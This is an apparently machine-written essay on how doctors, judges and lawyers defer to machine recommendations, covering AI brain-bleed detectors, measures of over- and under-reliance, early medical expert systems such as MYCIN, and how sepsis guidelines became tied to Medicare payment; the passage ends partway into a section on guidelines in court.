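# Deference to machine authority in professional work

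## What it means for a professional to defer to a machine

Doctors, judges, lawyers and welfare caseworkers now often make decisions with a computer's recommendation in front of them, such as a diagnosis, a score, a flag or a plan. A professional defers when she adopts the recommendation in place of her own judgement, rather than weighing it with everything else she knows. She still formally makes the decision, and the law and the public treat it as hers, so it matters how often professionals defer, why they do so, and whether deferring leads to better decisions.

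A radiologist in an emergency department reads a CT scan of a patient's head and sees no bleeding inside the skull. Software that checks the same scan marks a small area near the midline as a suspected bleed. She still has to sign a report. If she misses a real bleed, the patient may die because treatment was delayed, while reporting a bleed that isn't there would put a healthy person through more scans and perhaps a transfer to another hospital.

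How much weight a radiologist should give an AI's flag depends on the tool, and commercial tools differ greatly. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three products on 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital, where radiologists had read the scans without AI. The first reader, usually a trainee, had missed 24 of the 176 bleeds. The best product found 17 of those 24 and raised 39 false alarms across the whole set. Another found 3 of them and raised 94 false alarms. When the first reader saw nothing and the product flagged a bleed, the best product was right about three times in ten and the weaker one about three times in a hundred.

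Because brain bleeds are rare, even a fairly accurate detection tool is wrong most of the times it flags a scan. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program*, followed one product through 61,704 scans that radiologists in the United States read remotely. The software caught 75.6% of the bleeds and left 92.1% of the clear scans unflagged, but only 2.7% of the scans showed a bleed. In 10,000 such scans, it would flag about 204 of the 270 with bleeds and about 770 of the 9,730 without, so roughly one flag in five would be correct. Radiologists also took about a minute longer to read falsely flagged scans than unflagged ones. A radiologist using this product has good reason to discount a flag, though even a small chance of a bleed may be reason enough to look again.

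### Professional judgement and the licence to exercise it

Looking again, and deciding how much weight to give the second look, requires professional judgement, which means applying trained knowledge to a case that no rule settles in advance. The radiologist has to decide whether a faint white line is blood or calcium, a judge whether a witness is believable, and a caseworker whether a child is safe at home. Much of this skill comes from practice and is hard to write down.

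People who depend on professional work can rarely check it. A patient cannot read her own scan, and if she gets worse, she often cannot tell whether the advice was bad or she was unlucky. Licensing is the usual answer. The state reserves the work for people who have completed a recognised training, professional bodies discipline them, and courts can make them pay for negligence. The client gets a named person who owes her a duty of care, and using software does not discharge that duty. The D.C. Bar, the professional body for lawyers in Washington, advises its members against over-relying on generative AI for tasks that call for professional judgement, and holds them responsible for verifying its output.

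In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott used the word "jurisdiction" for a profession's recognised claim to a kind of work. Professions compete for jurisdictions in law, public opinion and the workplace. Reading scans, for example, falls within the jurisdiction of radiologists. Software does some of this work too, but it holds no licence and no disciplinary board can strike it off.

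Eliot Freidson, who studied the medical profession, emphasised autonomy, meaning a profession's control over its own work. *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* (Lamberts, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) summarises his account of professionalism as a way of organising work that places quality of service and professional judgement at the centre. The 20 Dutch hospital doctors interviewed for the paper saw a use for AI in paperwork and in parts of their analytical reasoning. They wanted a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the machine's output before it takes effect. They also worried about losing room for independent judgement.

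A machine's recommendation affects some parts of a professional's autonomy more than others. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Düvel and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing scheme that divides doctors' autonomy into seven parts. Three are social and economic: choice of specialty and place of practice, control over earnings, and control over the nature and volume of one's tasks. The other four are clinical: which patients to accept, how to diagnose and treat them, who evaluates the care, and how far a doctor directs other staff. A software flag on a scan most directly affects diagnosis, but it also affects evaluation, because the hospital may keep the flag and someone can later compare it with what the doctor wrote. Across the seven interview and survey studies the paper reviews, doctors often said that they should remain the final authority,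 and some feared liability for disagreeing with the software. Only one of the seven studies set out to recruit doctors who had used medical AI, so most of these opinions are about possible future use.

### Being believed and being obeyed

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of authority that are easy to confuse. A good weather forecaster has epistemic authority, because people believe her on the grounds that she is likely to be right. A police officer who closes a road has practical authority, because the law requires drivers to obey whatever they think of the officer's reasons.

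A tool can have epistemic authority without practical authority, or the reverse. A doctor who looks up a treatment on a website that her hospital neither bought nor requires gives the website only epistemic authority, because she can close the page without explaining why. If a manager demands a written justification each time a caseworker departs from a risk score, the score has practical authority over the caseworker even if he thinks it worthless, because he must spend an hour justifying himself whenever he disagrees with it.

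Professionals can feel pressure to defer to a machine even when they don't trust it over their own judgment. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists in a remote-reading practice that used such a tool. About half trusted the tool when it agreed with their own reading, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Yet 21 (32.3%) felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it, and one radiologist wrote that it "could potentially 'frame' me". At least 19 therefore felt vulnerable overriding a tool they did not trust when it contradicted their first impression.

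Nobody had ordered these radiologists to follow the software, and they remained responsible for the final reading. Their unease came from imagining how disagreeing with it might look afterwards. The survey asked about feelings toward one product in one practice, and it cannot show that anyone changed a report. But it suggests that a tool can acquire some practical authority even when no rule requires people to follow it.

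A machine's epistemic authority ought to rise and fall with the evidence of its accuracy, and a run of false alarms will usually weaken it. Its practical authority can persist even after everyone in the department knows that the tool is poor, because a rule, a contract or a fear of litigation is still in place.

### Measuring reliance

An override is a professional's decision to depart from a machine's recommendation. Professionals can err by following a wrong recommendation, which is called over-reliance, or by overriding a right one, which is called under-reliance. A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice, or the absence of it, without enough checking. Psychologists have studied this bias in many experiments.

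Each failure has its own rate. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the professional follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right ones that she overrides. Suppose that a tool gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them:

| | Followed | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Recommendation wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
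| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

She agrees with the tool in 88 of 100 cases. Her under-reliance rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%, and her over-reliance rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. If every case is a yes-or-no question, overriding wrong advice gives the right answer, so she is correct in 76 + 8 = 84 cases.

A hospital that tracked only the agreement rate would see 88% and learn very little. A colleague could reach the same figure by following all 80 right recommendations and 8 of the wrong ones, and she would be correct in 92 cases. Another could follow all 20 wrong ones and only 68 of the right ones, and be correct in 68. The relation is simple to write down. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *U* the under-reliance rate and *O* the over-reliance rate, then

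agreement = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)*O*.

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. By the same formula, agreement becomes less informative as tools improve. If a tool is right 98% of the time and *U* is still 5%, a professional who catches every error agrees with it in 93.1% of cases and one who catches none agrees in 95.1%, a difference few managers would notice.

In a real case from Moscow, radiologists agreed with software at almost the same rate, but their pattern of reliance was completely different. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of three commercial products with radiologists' reports on 3,409 head scans from 67 medical organisations. The reports and the software agreed on 89.6% of the scans. The software was wrong on 338 scans, with 293 false alarms and 45 missed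 bleeds, and the radiologists followed it in none of them, an over-reliance rate of zero. They overrode 16 of its 3,071 correct outputs, an under-reliance rate of about 0.5%.

These figures probably overstate the radiologists' performance. The experts who decided the correct answer for each scan could see both the original report and the software's output, and may have favoured their colleagues. Consulting the software was also optional, so a zero over-reliance rate could mean that the radiologists checked every flag carefully or that they never opened the results. In 12 scans, the software correctly marked a bleed but the radiologist reported none, and Khoruzhaya and colleagues could not establish why.

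Neither rate shows what the professional thought before she saw the advice. The table of 100 cases would be the same in two different scenarios. In the first, she had already reached the tool's answer in all 88 cases where they agree, including the 12 where both are wrong. She never deferred, and she would have been correct in 84 cases without the tool. In the second, she began with the right answer in those 12 cases and the wrong answer in 10 of the 76 where both are right, and switched to the tool's answer each time. She deferred 22 times, and the tool left her slightly worse off, since she would have been correct in 86 cases alone.

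To tell them apart, researchers have to record a judgement, show the recommendation and record the judgement again, or else compare similar professionals who work with and without the tool. The Stockholm and Moscow studies each have only half of the data needed. Järlevi and colleagues had readings made without AI, but not what the same people would have done after seeing its output, so they modelled a radiologist who accepts every correct flag and dismisses every false one. On that assumption, adding the best product raises the share of bleeds that the first reader catches from 86.4% to 96.0%. The Moscow data contain the final reports but no first impressions. They show that real readers do not always accept correct flags, since radiologists left out 12 bleeds that the AI had correctly flagged.

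Deference is not in itself an error. If the radiologist alone were correct in 70 cases out of 100 and the tool in 80, following the tool every time would serve her patients better than ignoring it, even though her over-reliance rate would be 100%. Whether professionals ought to defer on those grounds is a separate and harder question.

### How widely professionals use AI

Doctors' use of AI has grown fast, though much of it does not involve recommending a diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and early February, 72% of US doctors who answered the question had brought at least one AI tool into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical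 research and standards of care. Only 17% used AI for help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

That 17% may understate how often AI informs clinical decisions, because doctors can ask about a patient using a tool they think of as a reference work. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed 271 million queries to OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Its monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About a third of doctors' queries concerned treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. About 70% of surgeons' queries were about non-surgical topics, where surgeons are less able to notice a bad answer. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors.

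Judges use AI less. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, 112 of whom replied. Of those, 38.4% had never used an AI tool in their judicial work, and only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents. In their chambers, 20.4% of the judges formally prohibited AI, a third permitted or encouraged it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Because fewer than one in four replied, judges with strong views on AI may be over-represented, and only six appeals judges took part.

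Practising lawyers report much heavier use. In a Bloomberg Law survey of more than 700 lawyers, 83% used AI (*83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag*, 2026). LexisNexis, which sells AI research tools to law firms, surveyed 543 legal professionals in September and found that 94% used AI for legal work and 74% did so at least once a week. One in ten said they now depended on it to do their job (*Lawyer preference for AI grounded in legal sources rises to 81%*, 2026).

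## Why accurate medical expert systems gained no authority

The first medical programs to match specialists were expert systems, built in the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned from knowledge written down by human specialists. At least one did as well as specialists in a blinded test, but few doctors ever came to rely on them. By contrast, doctors and lawyers took up the AI tools of the 2020s within a few years. Nobody required doctors to use the expert systems, so their history shows how much doctors will rely on a program for its accuracy alone.

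### How MYCIN reached its advice

A group at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for severe infections, first blood infections and later meningitis. Doctors usually have to start treating these infections before the laboratory has identified the organism.

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules, almost 500 of them by 1978, which the group drew up with infectious-disease specialists. One rule, which Shortliffe describes in *Details of the Consultation System*, applies to organisms that are gram-negative (as shown by a standard dye test), rod-shaped and aerobic (able to grow in oxygen). It assigns a certainty factor of 0.8 to the conclusion that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The specialist chose this number on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

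The facts about the patient carried certainty factors too. Suppose the dye test was certain (1.0), the rod shape fairly certain (0.8) and the need for oxygen less so (0.6). MYCIN took the lowest of the three and multiplied it by the rule's own factor, here also 0.8, giving 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If a second rule supported the same conclusion at 0.4, the program closed 40% of the remaining gap to certainty, giving 0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.69.

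These numbers were not probabilities, and *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that their original definition was inconsistent with how the program combined them. The builders had noticed several such weaknesses. According to their account in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they shelved a more rigorous scheme largely because the program's decisions were already excellent.

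MYCIN worked backwards from a question to the facts it needed, a method called backward chaining. It began with the question of whether the patient had an organism that required treatment. One rule made that depend on whether the organism was causing significant disease. Another counted an organism as probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body, such as the blood. No rule could work out where the sample came from, so the program asked the doctor. It asked for most laboratory results directly, and for other facts only when its rules could not supply them.

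The doctor could also question the program. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether the laboratory added a certain enzyme to a blood culture. If the user types WHY, the program displays the rule it is trying to apply, which would help decide whether the organism is a contaminant. Typing WHY again displays the rule that needs that conclusion, and each further WHY moves one rule up the chain. Typing HOW shows which rules or answers led to an earlier conclusion. The builders believed that doctors would not take advice from a program whose reasoning they could not inspect.

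### The blinded test

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, *Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

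| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

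MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so it is fair to say that it performed as well as the faculty. Its score of 65% was better than it sounds, because the judges often disagreed with one another. In one case they split four to four on MYCIN's choice of penicillin, which counted as a rejection because acceptance required a majority. The four who accepted the choice had prescribed penicillin themselves.

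Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged. The design also left out most of what happens on a ward, because someone had already examined each patient, gathered the results and written them up, and no doctor had to decide whether to follow the program.

### Why MYCIN never reached the ward

No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, its builders explain that most physicians seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics, even though studies had found frequent errors. A doctor who did want advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the shared research machine was busy, a consultation could have taken 30 minutes to an hour.

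Other reasons had little to do with doctors. Two of the project's infectious-disease specialists were leaving Stanford, funding to extend the medical rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to move on to new problems. Work on the program stopped in late 1978. Within five years a new generation of antibiotics had made its advice out of date, so the accuracy that Yu and colleagues measured would not have lasted without constant updates.

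MYCIN's builders planned a trial on the wards but never ran it because they expected the program to fail there, so it would be wrong to say that doctors rejected it. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, they described their early "better mousetrap" theory as naive. They had assumed that the world would adopt a program if it solved an important problem well enough. They also thought that the consultation format put doctors in the awkward position of asking a machine for help, which was hard to sell in medicine.

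Their next program, ONCOCIN, fitted into work that doctors already did. From May 1981 it helped doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic manage patients enrolled in experimental chemotherapy plans. The doctor spent five to seven minutes entering the results of the visit on a screen laid out like the paper form she would otherwise have filled in. The program then proposed a treatment that she could accept or change. Doctors used it, but only on a limited scale. ONCOCIN also had an advantage over MYCIN because much of its advice came from written treatment plans that the clinic had already adopted.

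### INTERNIST-1 and the "Greek Oracle"

MYCIN covered a few kinds of infection. INTERNIST-1, which a University of Pittsburgh team began in 1971, was meant to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. Its medical authority was Jack Myers, a former head of the university's department of medicine whom leading clinicians consulted on their hardest cases. The program's profile of each disease listed about 85 findings on average, each with one score for how strongly it pointed to the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had it.

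The evidence for INTERNIST-1 was weaker than that for MYCIN. *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published. The program did about as well as the hospital's clinicians but worse than the experts who discussed the cases for the journal. It could not reason about anatomy or the order in which symptoms appeared, and it could not explain its conclusions. Its creators judged it too unreliable for clinical use, so doctors had good reason not to defer to it.

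INTERNIST-1 was also slow. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that one case took 60 to 90 minutes, including translating the patient's findings into the program's vocabulary. But he and his colleague Fred Masarie came to think there was a more fundamental problem than speed. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that early developers had chosen an over-ambitious model of what a diagnostic program should do, and that this had contributed to its poor acceptance. In the oracle model, the doctor supplies the data, waits and receives a verdict. Miller objected that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard. They usually have a particular question, but they have to hand the whole problem to the oracle to get an answer.

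The team rebuilt the program as Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on a personal computer and left the doctor in charge. The doctor could look up which findings best confirm a suspected disease, enter a few puzzling findings to see which diseases would explain them, or propose a diagnosis and see the findings for and against it. Most answers took between a few seconds and a few minutes. QMR gave doctors evidence to weigh, whereas the oracle model had relied on their deference.

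QMR did not last either. Masarie left the university in 1990 to found a company that sold it, and a larger firm soon bought the business, but sales eventually faltered and it is no longer on the market. Miller suspects poor training was the reason. When the team taught the program at meetings of the American College of Physicians, capable doctors could not use it productively after an hour's lecture and demonstration. To do so, they had to work through their own problems with an experienced user beside them.

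### A program that reached the wards

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds chose a much smaller problem, diagnosing patients who arrive at hospital with sudden abdominal pain. The surgeon has to decide quickly whether to operate. An inflamed appendix may burst if she waits, but if she operates needlessly she puts the patient through the surgery without any benefit. The Leeds program used Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, to calculate which disease was most likely given the new patient's symptoms. It based the calculation on records of earlier patients, which showed how common each disease was and how often each symptom occurred with it.

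*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) reports the group's first trial of a diagnostic program, which they ran alongside the doctors on 304 patients as they came in. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw each patient.

The doctors also improved. In a later report on the Leeds work, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks found that the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4% during the trial, and that needless operations dropped sharply. After the trial closed in August 1972, both figures rose again towards their old levels. The researchers suggested that doctors may have benefited from constant feedback on their diagnoses and from the discipline of collecting the data the computer required. If so, much of the benefit came without doctors deferring to the computer.

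*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), a later and larger study, compared periods before and after eight centres introduced the system, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The accuracy of doctors' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the rate of burst appendices halved. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the computer's advice from that of the feedback and discipline that came with it, but the study does show that hundreds of doctors were willing to work with such a program.

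The accuracy itself then came into doubt. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a program for the same task on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' theorem had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. A Scottish surgeon who trusted the Leeds result would have been following a program less accurate than her colleagues. Differences in patients or in how doctors record symptoms could explain why such a program did well in one place and badly in another.

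### What doctors said they would accept

Teach and Shortliffe, who helped build MYCIN, surveyed 146 physicians around 1980 for *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors who had not. The physicians rated possible features of an advisory program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its advice came first, at 1.42. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, so the doctors did not demand perfection.

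The lowest score, −0.80, went to the idea that such a program should become the standard for acceptable medical practice. These doctors were willing to grant some epistemic authority to a machine that gave its reasons, in that they would listen to it, but they granted it no practical authority and did not want anyone to measure their work against it.

The doctors in this sample probably viewed the programs more favorably than most doctors did. More than half had chosen to attend a course on the subject, and nearly all had ties to a university. Only 41% of the doctors surveyed outside the course replied. Doctors in private practice, who make up most of the profession, were less optimistic than academics.

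### Testing the usual explanations

The evidence here offers little support for the common explanation that these programs failed because of fear of lawsuits. On average, the doctors in the survey thought serious legal and ethical problems somewhat unlikely. MYCIN's builders mentioned liability as a reason doctors needed explanations, since a physician who prescribes a drug without understanding why may be negligent. None of these histories describes a lawsuit, or a hospital that withdrew a program for fear of one.

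Slow data entry is a much better supported explanation. It was among the builders' main reasons for keeping MYCIN off the wards, it made INTERNIST-1 impractical, and ONCOCIN gained users after its designers had dealt with it. Yet QMR answered many questions in seconds and its use still declined, so speed was not enough. Much of what happens to a recommendation still depends on hospital routines.

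The role of professional resistance is harder to judge. The survey found that doctors readily accepted programs that assisted them but were less receptive to those that took over their tasks. Surgeons were the least receptive group. This suggests that doctors were motivated more by protecting their jurisdiction than by a general dislike of computers. But MYCIN never reached its intended users, and when the Leeds program did, many were willing to take part.

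Narrow scope counted against MYCIN, since few doctors would learn a system that helped only with meningitis and blood infections. But it does not explain why expert systems in general gained no authority, because a narrow tool can do well if the problem is common and urgent. The Leeds program dealt with a single complaint and reached eight centres, while INTERNIST-1 had the widest scope and was not fit for clinical use.

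Simpler programs were more widely used. In *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Miller (1994) agreed that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, but objected to calling the field a failure because many diagnostic programs, most of them simple, had become common.

MYCIN is the clearest evidence that accuracy alone did not confer authority. It matched specialists in a blinded test and could explain its reasoning, but its builders still saw too little reason to have doctors use it. In Leeds, decisions improved only during the trial that brought the computer, the forms and the feedback onto the ward.

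## How guidelines and checklists became binding on doctors

The doctors whom Teach and Shortliffe surveyed around 1980 gave their lowest rating to the idea that a computer program should become the standard for acceptable practice. Clinical guidelines, which are published recommendations for the care of a condition, have since come close to being that standard. They began as printed advice that doctors were free to ignore. By 2026 a US hospital could lose Medicare money if its doctors failed to repeat a blood test within six hours.

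Guidelines became binding gradually. Reviewers collected the evidence, professional bodies endorsed recommendations based on it, and regulators turned some of those recommendations into measures of hospital quality. Medicare, the US public insurer mainly for people aged 65 and over, tied payment to the measures. Hospitals built reminders into their software, and lawyers on both sides cited guidelines in court. Each step made it harder for doctors to disagree with the guidelines, and most steps required no new evidence that the advice was right.

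### Evidence-based medicine and the "cookbook" objection

For most of the twentieth century, governments controlled the quality of medical care by regulating who could practise. *The Emergence of Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Weisz et al., 2007) dates the growing effort to standardise medical procedures as well as credentials from the 1960s. The first guidelines mostly recorded the opinions of experts at specialty conferences. *Launching Clinical and Public Health Guidelines* (Florez, 2024) gives the nickname for this method, GOBSAT, short for "Good Old Boys Sat Around the Table".

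Advocates of evidence-based medicine, a movement named at McMaster University in Canada in the early 1990s, wanted doctors to rely less on senior colleagues' opinions and more on systematic reviews. Reviewers state their question and search method in advance, collect every study that qualifies, and grade how far each can be trusted. Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Evidence based medicine*, defined the movement's aim as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in the care of individual patients. They pointed out that a doctor in general medicine would have to read 19 articles a day, every day of the year, to keep up with the journals. British consultants reported reading for well under an hour a week.

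A guideline lets a doctor rely on a committee that has read the research. When she defers to it, she defers to colleagues rather than to a machine. The National Academies' *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) cites an international database that listed more than 3,700 guidelines from 39 countries.

Critics called the result "cookbook medicine". They argued that committees write guidelines for a typical patient, and that a doctor who follows them may miss what is unusual about a particular patient. Sackett and colleagues replied that outside evidence "can inform, but can never replace, individual clinical expertise", because the doctor has to decide whether a guideline fits the patient. They also said that managers who used evidence-based medicine to cut costs would be misusing it.

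The advocates had some evidence that guidelines worked. In *Effect of Clinical Guidelines on Medical Practice* (1993), Jeremy Grimshaw and Ian Russell reviewed 59 rigorous evaluations and found that the care doctors gave had improved in all but four. Only 11 evaluations had measured patient outcomes, and nine of those reported an improvement.

But the reply to the cookbook objection holds only while doctors have the right to decide that a guideline does not fit a patient. Sackett and colleagues included that right in their definition of evidence-based medicine, but they could not make regulators or insurers respect it.

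### From one trial to a Medicare payment rule

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, and doctors often have to start treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. In 2001 Emanuel Rivers and colleagues published a trial from an emergency department in Detroit. For six hours, doctors gave one group fluids, drugs and blood transfusions to bring blood pressure, oxygen levels and other readings to set targets. In that group 30.5% died, compared with 46.5% of patients who had standard treatment. *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* recounts that hospitals quickly took up the protocol. In 2004 it entered the guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international effort led by critical-care specialists.

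Publishing a guideline seldom changes what doctors do. *Assessment of implementation methods in sepsis* explains that the Surviving Sepsis Campaign therefore worked with the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, to condense its guidelines into "bundles", short sets of steps that staff must complete together by a deadline. The campaign later collected records on 29,470 patients at 218 hospitals and found that mortality was lower where compliance with the bundles was high.

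In 2006, Peter Eichacker, Charles Natanson and Robert Danner objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the drug company Eli Lilly had paid for much of the campaign, whose guidelines recommended Lilly's sepsis drug. Lilly withdrew the drug in 2011 after a further trial found no benefit. In 2014 and 2015, three large trials in the United States, Australasia and the United Kingdom found that the Rivers protocol saved no more lives than usual care. By that time usual care often included early antibiotics and fluids, so the trials were evidence against the rigid targets more than against treating sepsis quickly.

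In October 2015, a few months after the last of these trials, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began requiring hospitals to report how often they complied with a sepsis bundle called SEP-1. The bundle left out most of the Rivers targets but kept strict deadlines and a fixed dose of fluid. Within three hours, staff must take blood cultures, start antibiotics and measure lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. If the patient's blood pressure is low or the lactate very high, they must also give 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2.4 litres for someone weighing 80 kilograms. If the first lactate result is raised, they must repeat the test within six hours. The bundle requires further steps for patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis.

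A case passes SEP-1 only if staff complete every required step on time. Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, reviewed 590 cases at four teaching hospitals, of which 255 failed. Staff gave too little fluid in 79 of the failed cases, did not repeat the lactate test in 50 and started antibiotics late in 42. The measure treats a missing repeat test the same as a late antibiotic, though few doctors would call them equally serious.

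At first, a hospital that failed to submit its quality data to Medicare lost a quarter of its annual payment increase (CMS, *FY 2024 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS) and Long-Term Care Hospital*, 2023), but one that reported a poor sepsis score lost nothing. In August 2023 CMS decided to tie payment to performance as well, by adding the sepsis measure, SEP-1, to its Value-Based Purchasing Program from fiscal year 2026 (AAMC, *CMS Releases FY 2024 IPPS Final Rule*). The programme withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to their quality scores (Coronis Health, *2026 IPPS Final Rule*). Only part of that 2% depends on sepsis, because the programme also scores hospitals on other measures.

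Complying with the sepsis bundle can take up to 141 tasks and three hours of documentation for a single case, according to Pepper, Jaswal and colleagues (2018) in *Evidence Underpinning the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle*. Hospitals have tried to make compliance easier by building the bundle into their records. Nassem (2025), in *Improving CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle Compliance With Additional Documentation Measures*, describes a community teaching hospital where 57% of cases complied and managers wanted 69%. They added a sepsis order set to the electronic record so that doctors could order the bundle's tests and treatments together, and then sent trainees monthly education sheets. When neither step reached the target, they required staff to complete a paper sepsis sheet, so even a doctor who had never read the guideline would have to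 fill in a form based on it.

SEP-1 is binding in the sense that failing to comply costs hospitals money, but they comply in only about 49% of cases on average, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

Researchers still lack good evidence that the measure saves lives. Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, found 17 studies, none of which was randomised or at low risk of bias. Twelve examined whether compliance was associated with fewer deaths, and five found that it was. The largest of those five, with 245,740 Medicare patients, found that the death rate was 5.7 percentage points lower with compliance. Another study, of 252,599 Medicare patients, compared hospitals by their compliance rates and found no association with deaths. Five studies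 compared deaths before and after SEP-1 was introduced. Only one found a fall, and it did not adjust for the existing trend.

Rhee and colleagues offer a good explanation for the apparent benefit. Patients who arrive confused, without a fever or with another serious illness are harder to diagnose and treat on schedule, and many of them are also more likely to die. In the raw figures, 11.9% of patients with compliant care died, against 16.1% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how complicated their cases were, the odds ratio for death moved from 0.60, which favours compliance, to 1.08, which indicates no benefit. The estimate is imprecise because only 81 patients died. Its confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 1.91, so a real benefit or a real harm remains possible.

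In October 2023 the Infectious Diseases Society of America and five other professional bodies recommended that Medicare retire SEP-1 and measure patients' outcomes instead. They worried that doctors were giving antibiotics to patients who did not need them. Other medical societies and patient groups defend the measure because it has made hospitals take sepsis more seriously. SEP-1 was still tied to payment in August 2026 (Smith and Leibowitz, 2026, *Effect of Sepsis Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance and Implementation on Mortality*). Medicare has since added an outcome measure, which counts sepsis patients who return to hospital within 30 days, but it will not affect payment until fiscal 2030 (Becker's Hospital Review, *CMS finalizes 2.3% hospital pay bump, mandatory joint replacement model*).

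A SEP-1 score, like the agreement rate for an AI tool, does not show how often doctors were right to comply. Medicare's specifications now accept a smaller dose of fluid if the doctor records the amount and a reason, such as heart failure. Doctors may therefore override the bundle, but they have to write a justification that compliance does not require.

### Guidelines in court

A patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, the level the law expects of a competent professional. Each side usually calls medical experts to say what that level is. A guideline can support either side, and in the 1990s Maine tried to use guidelines to protect doctors from malpractice claims.

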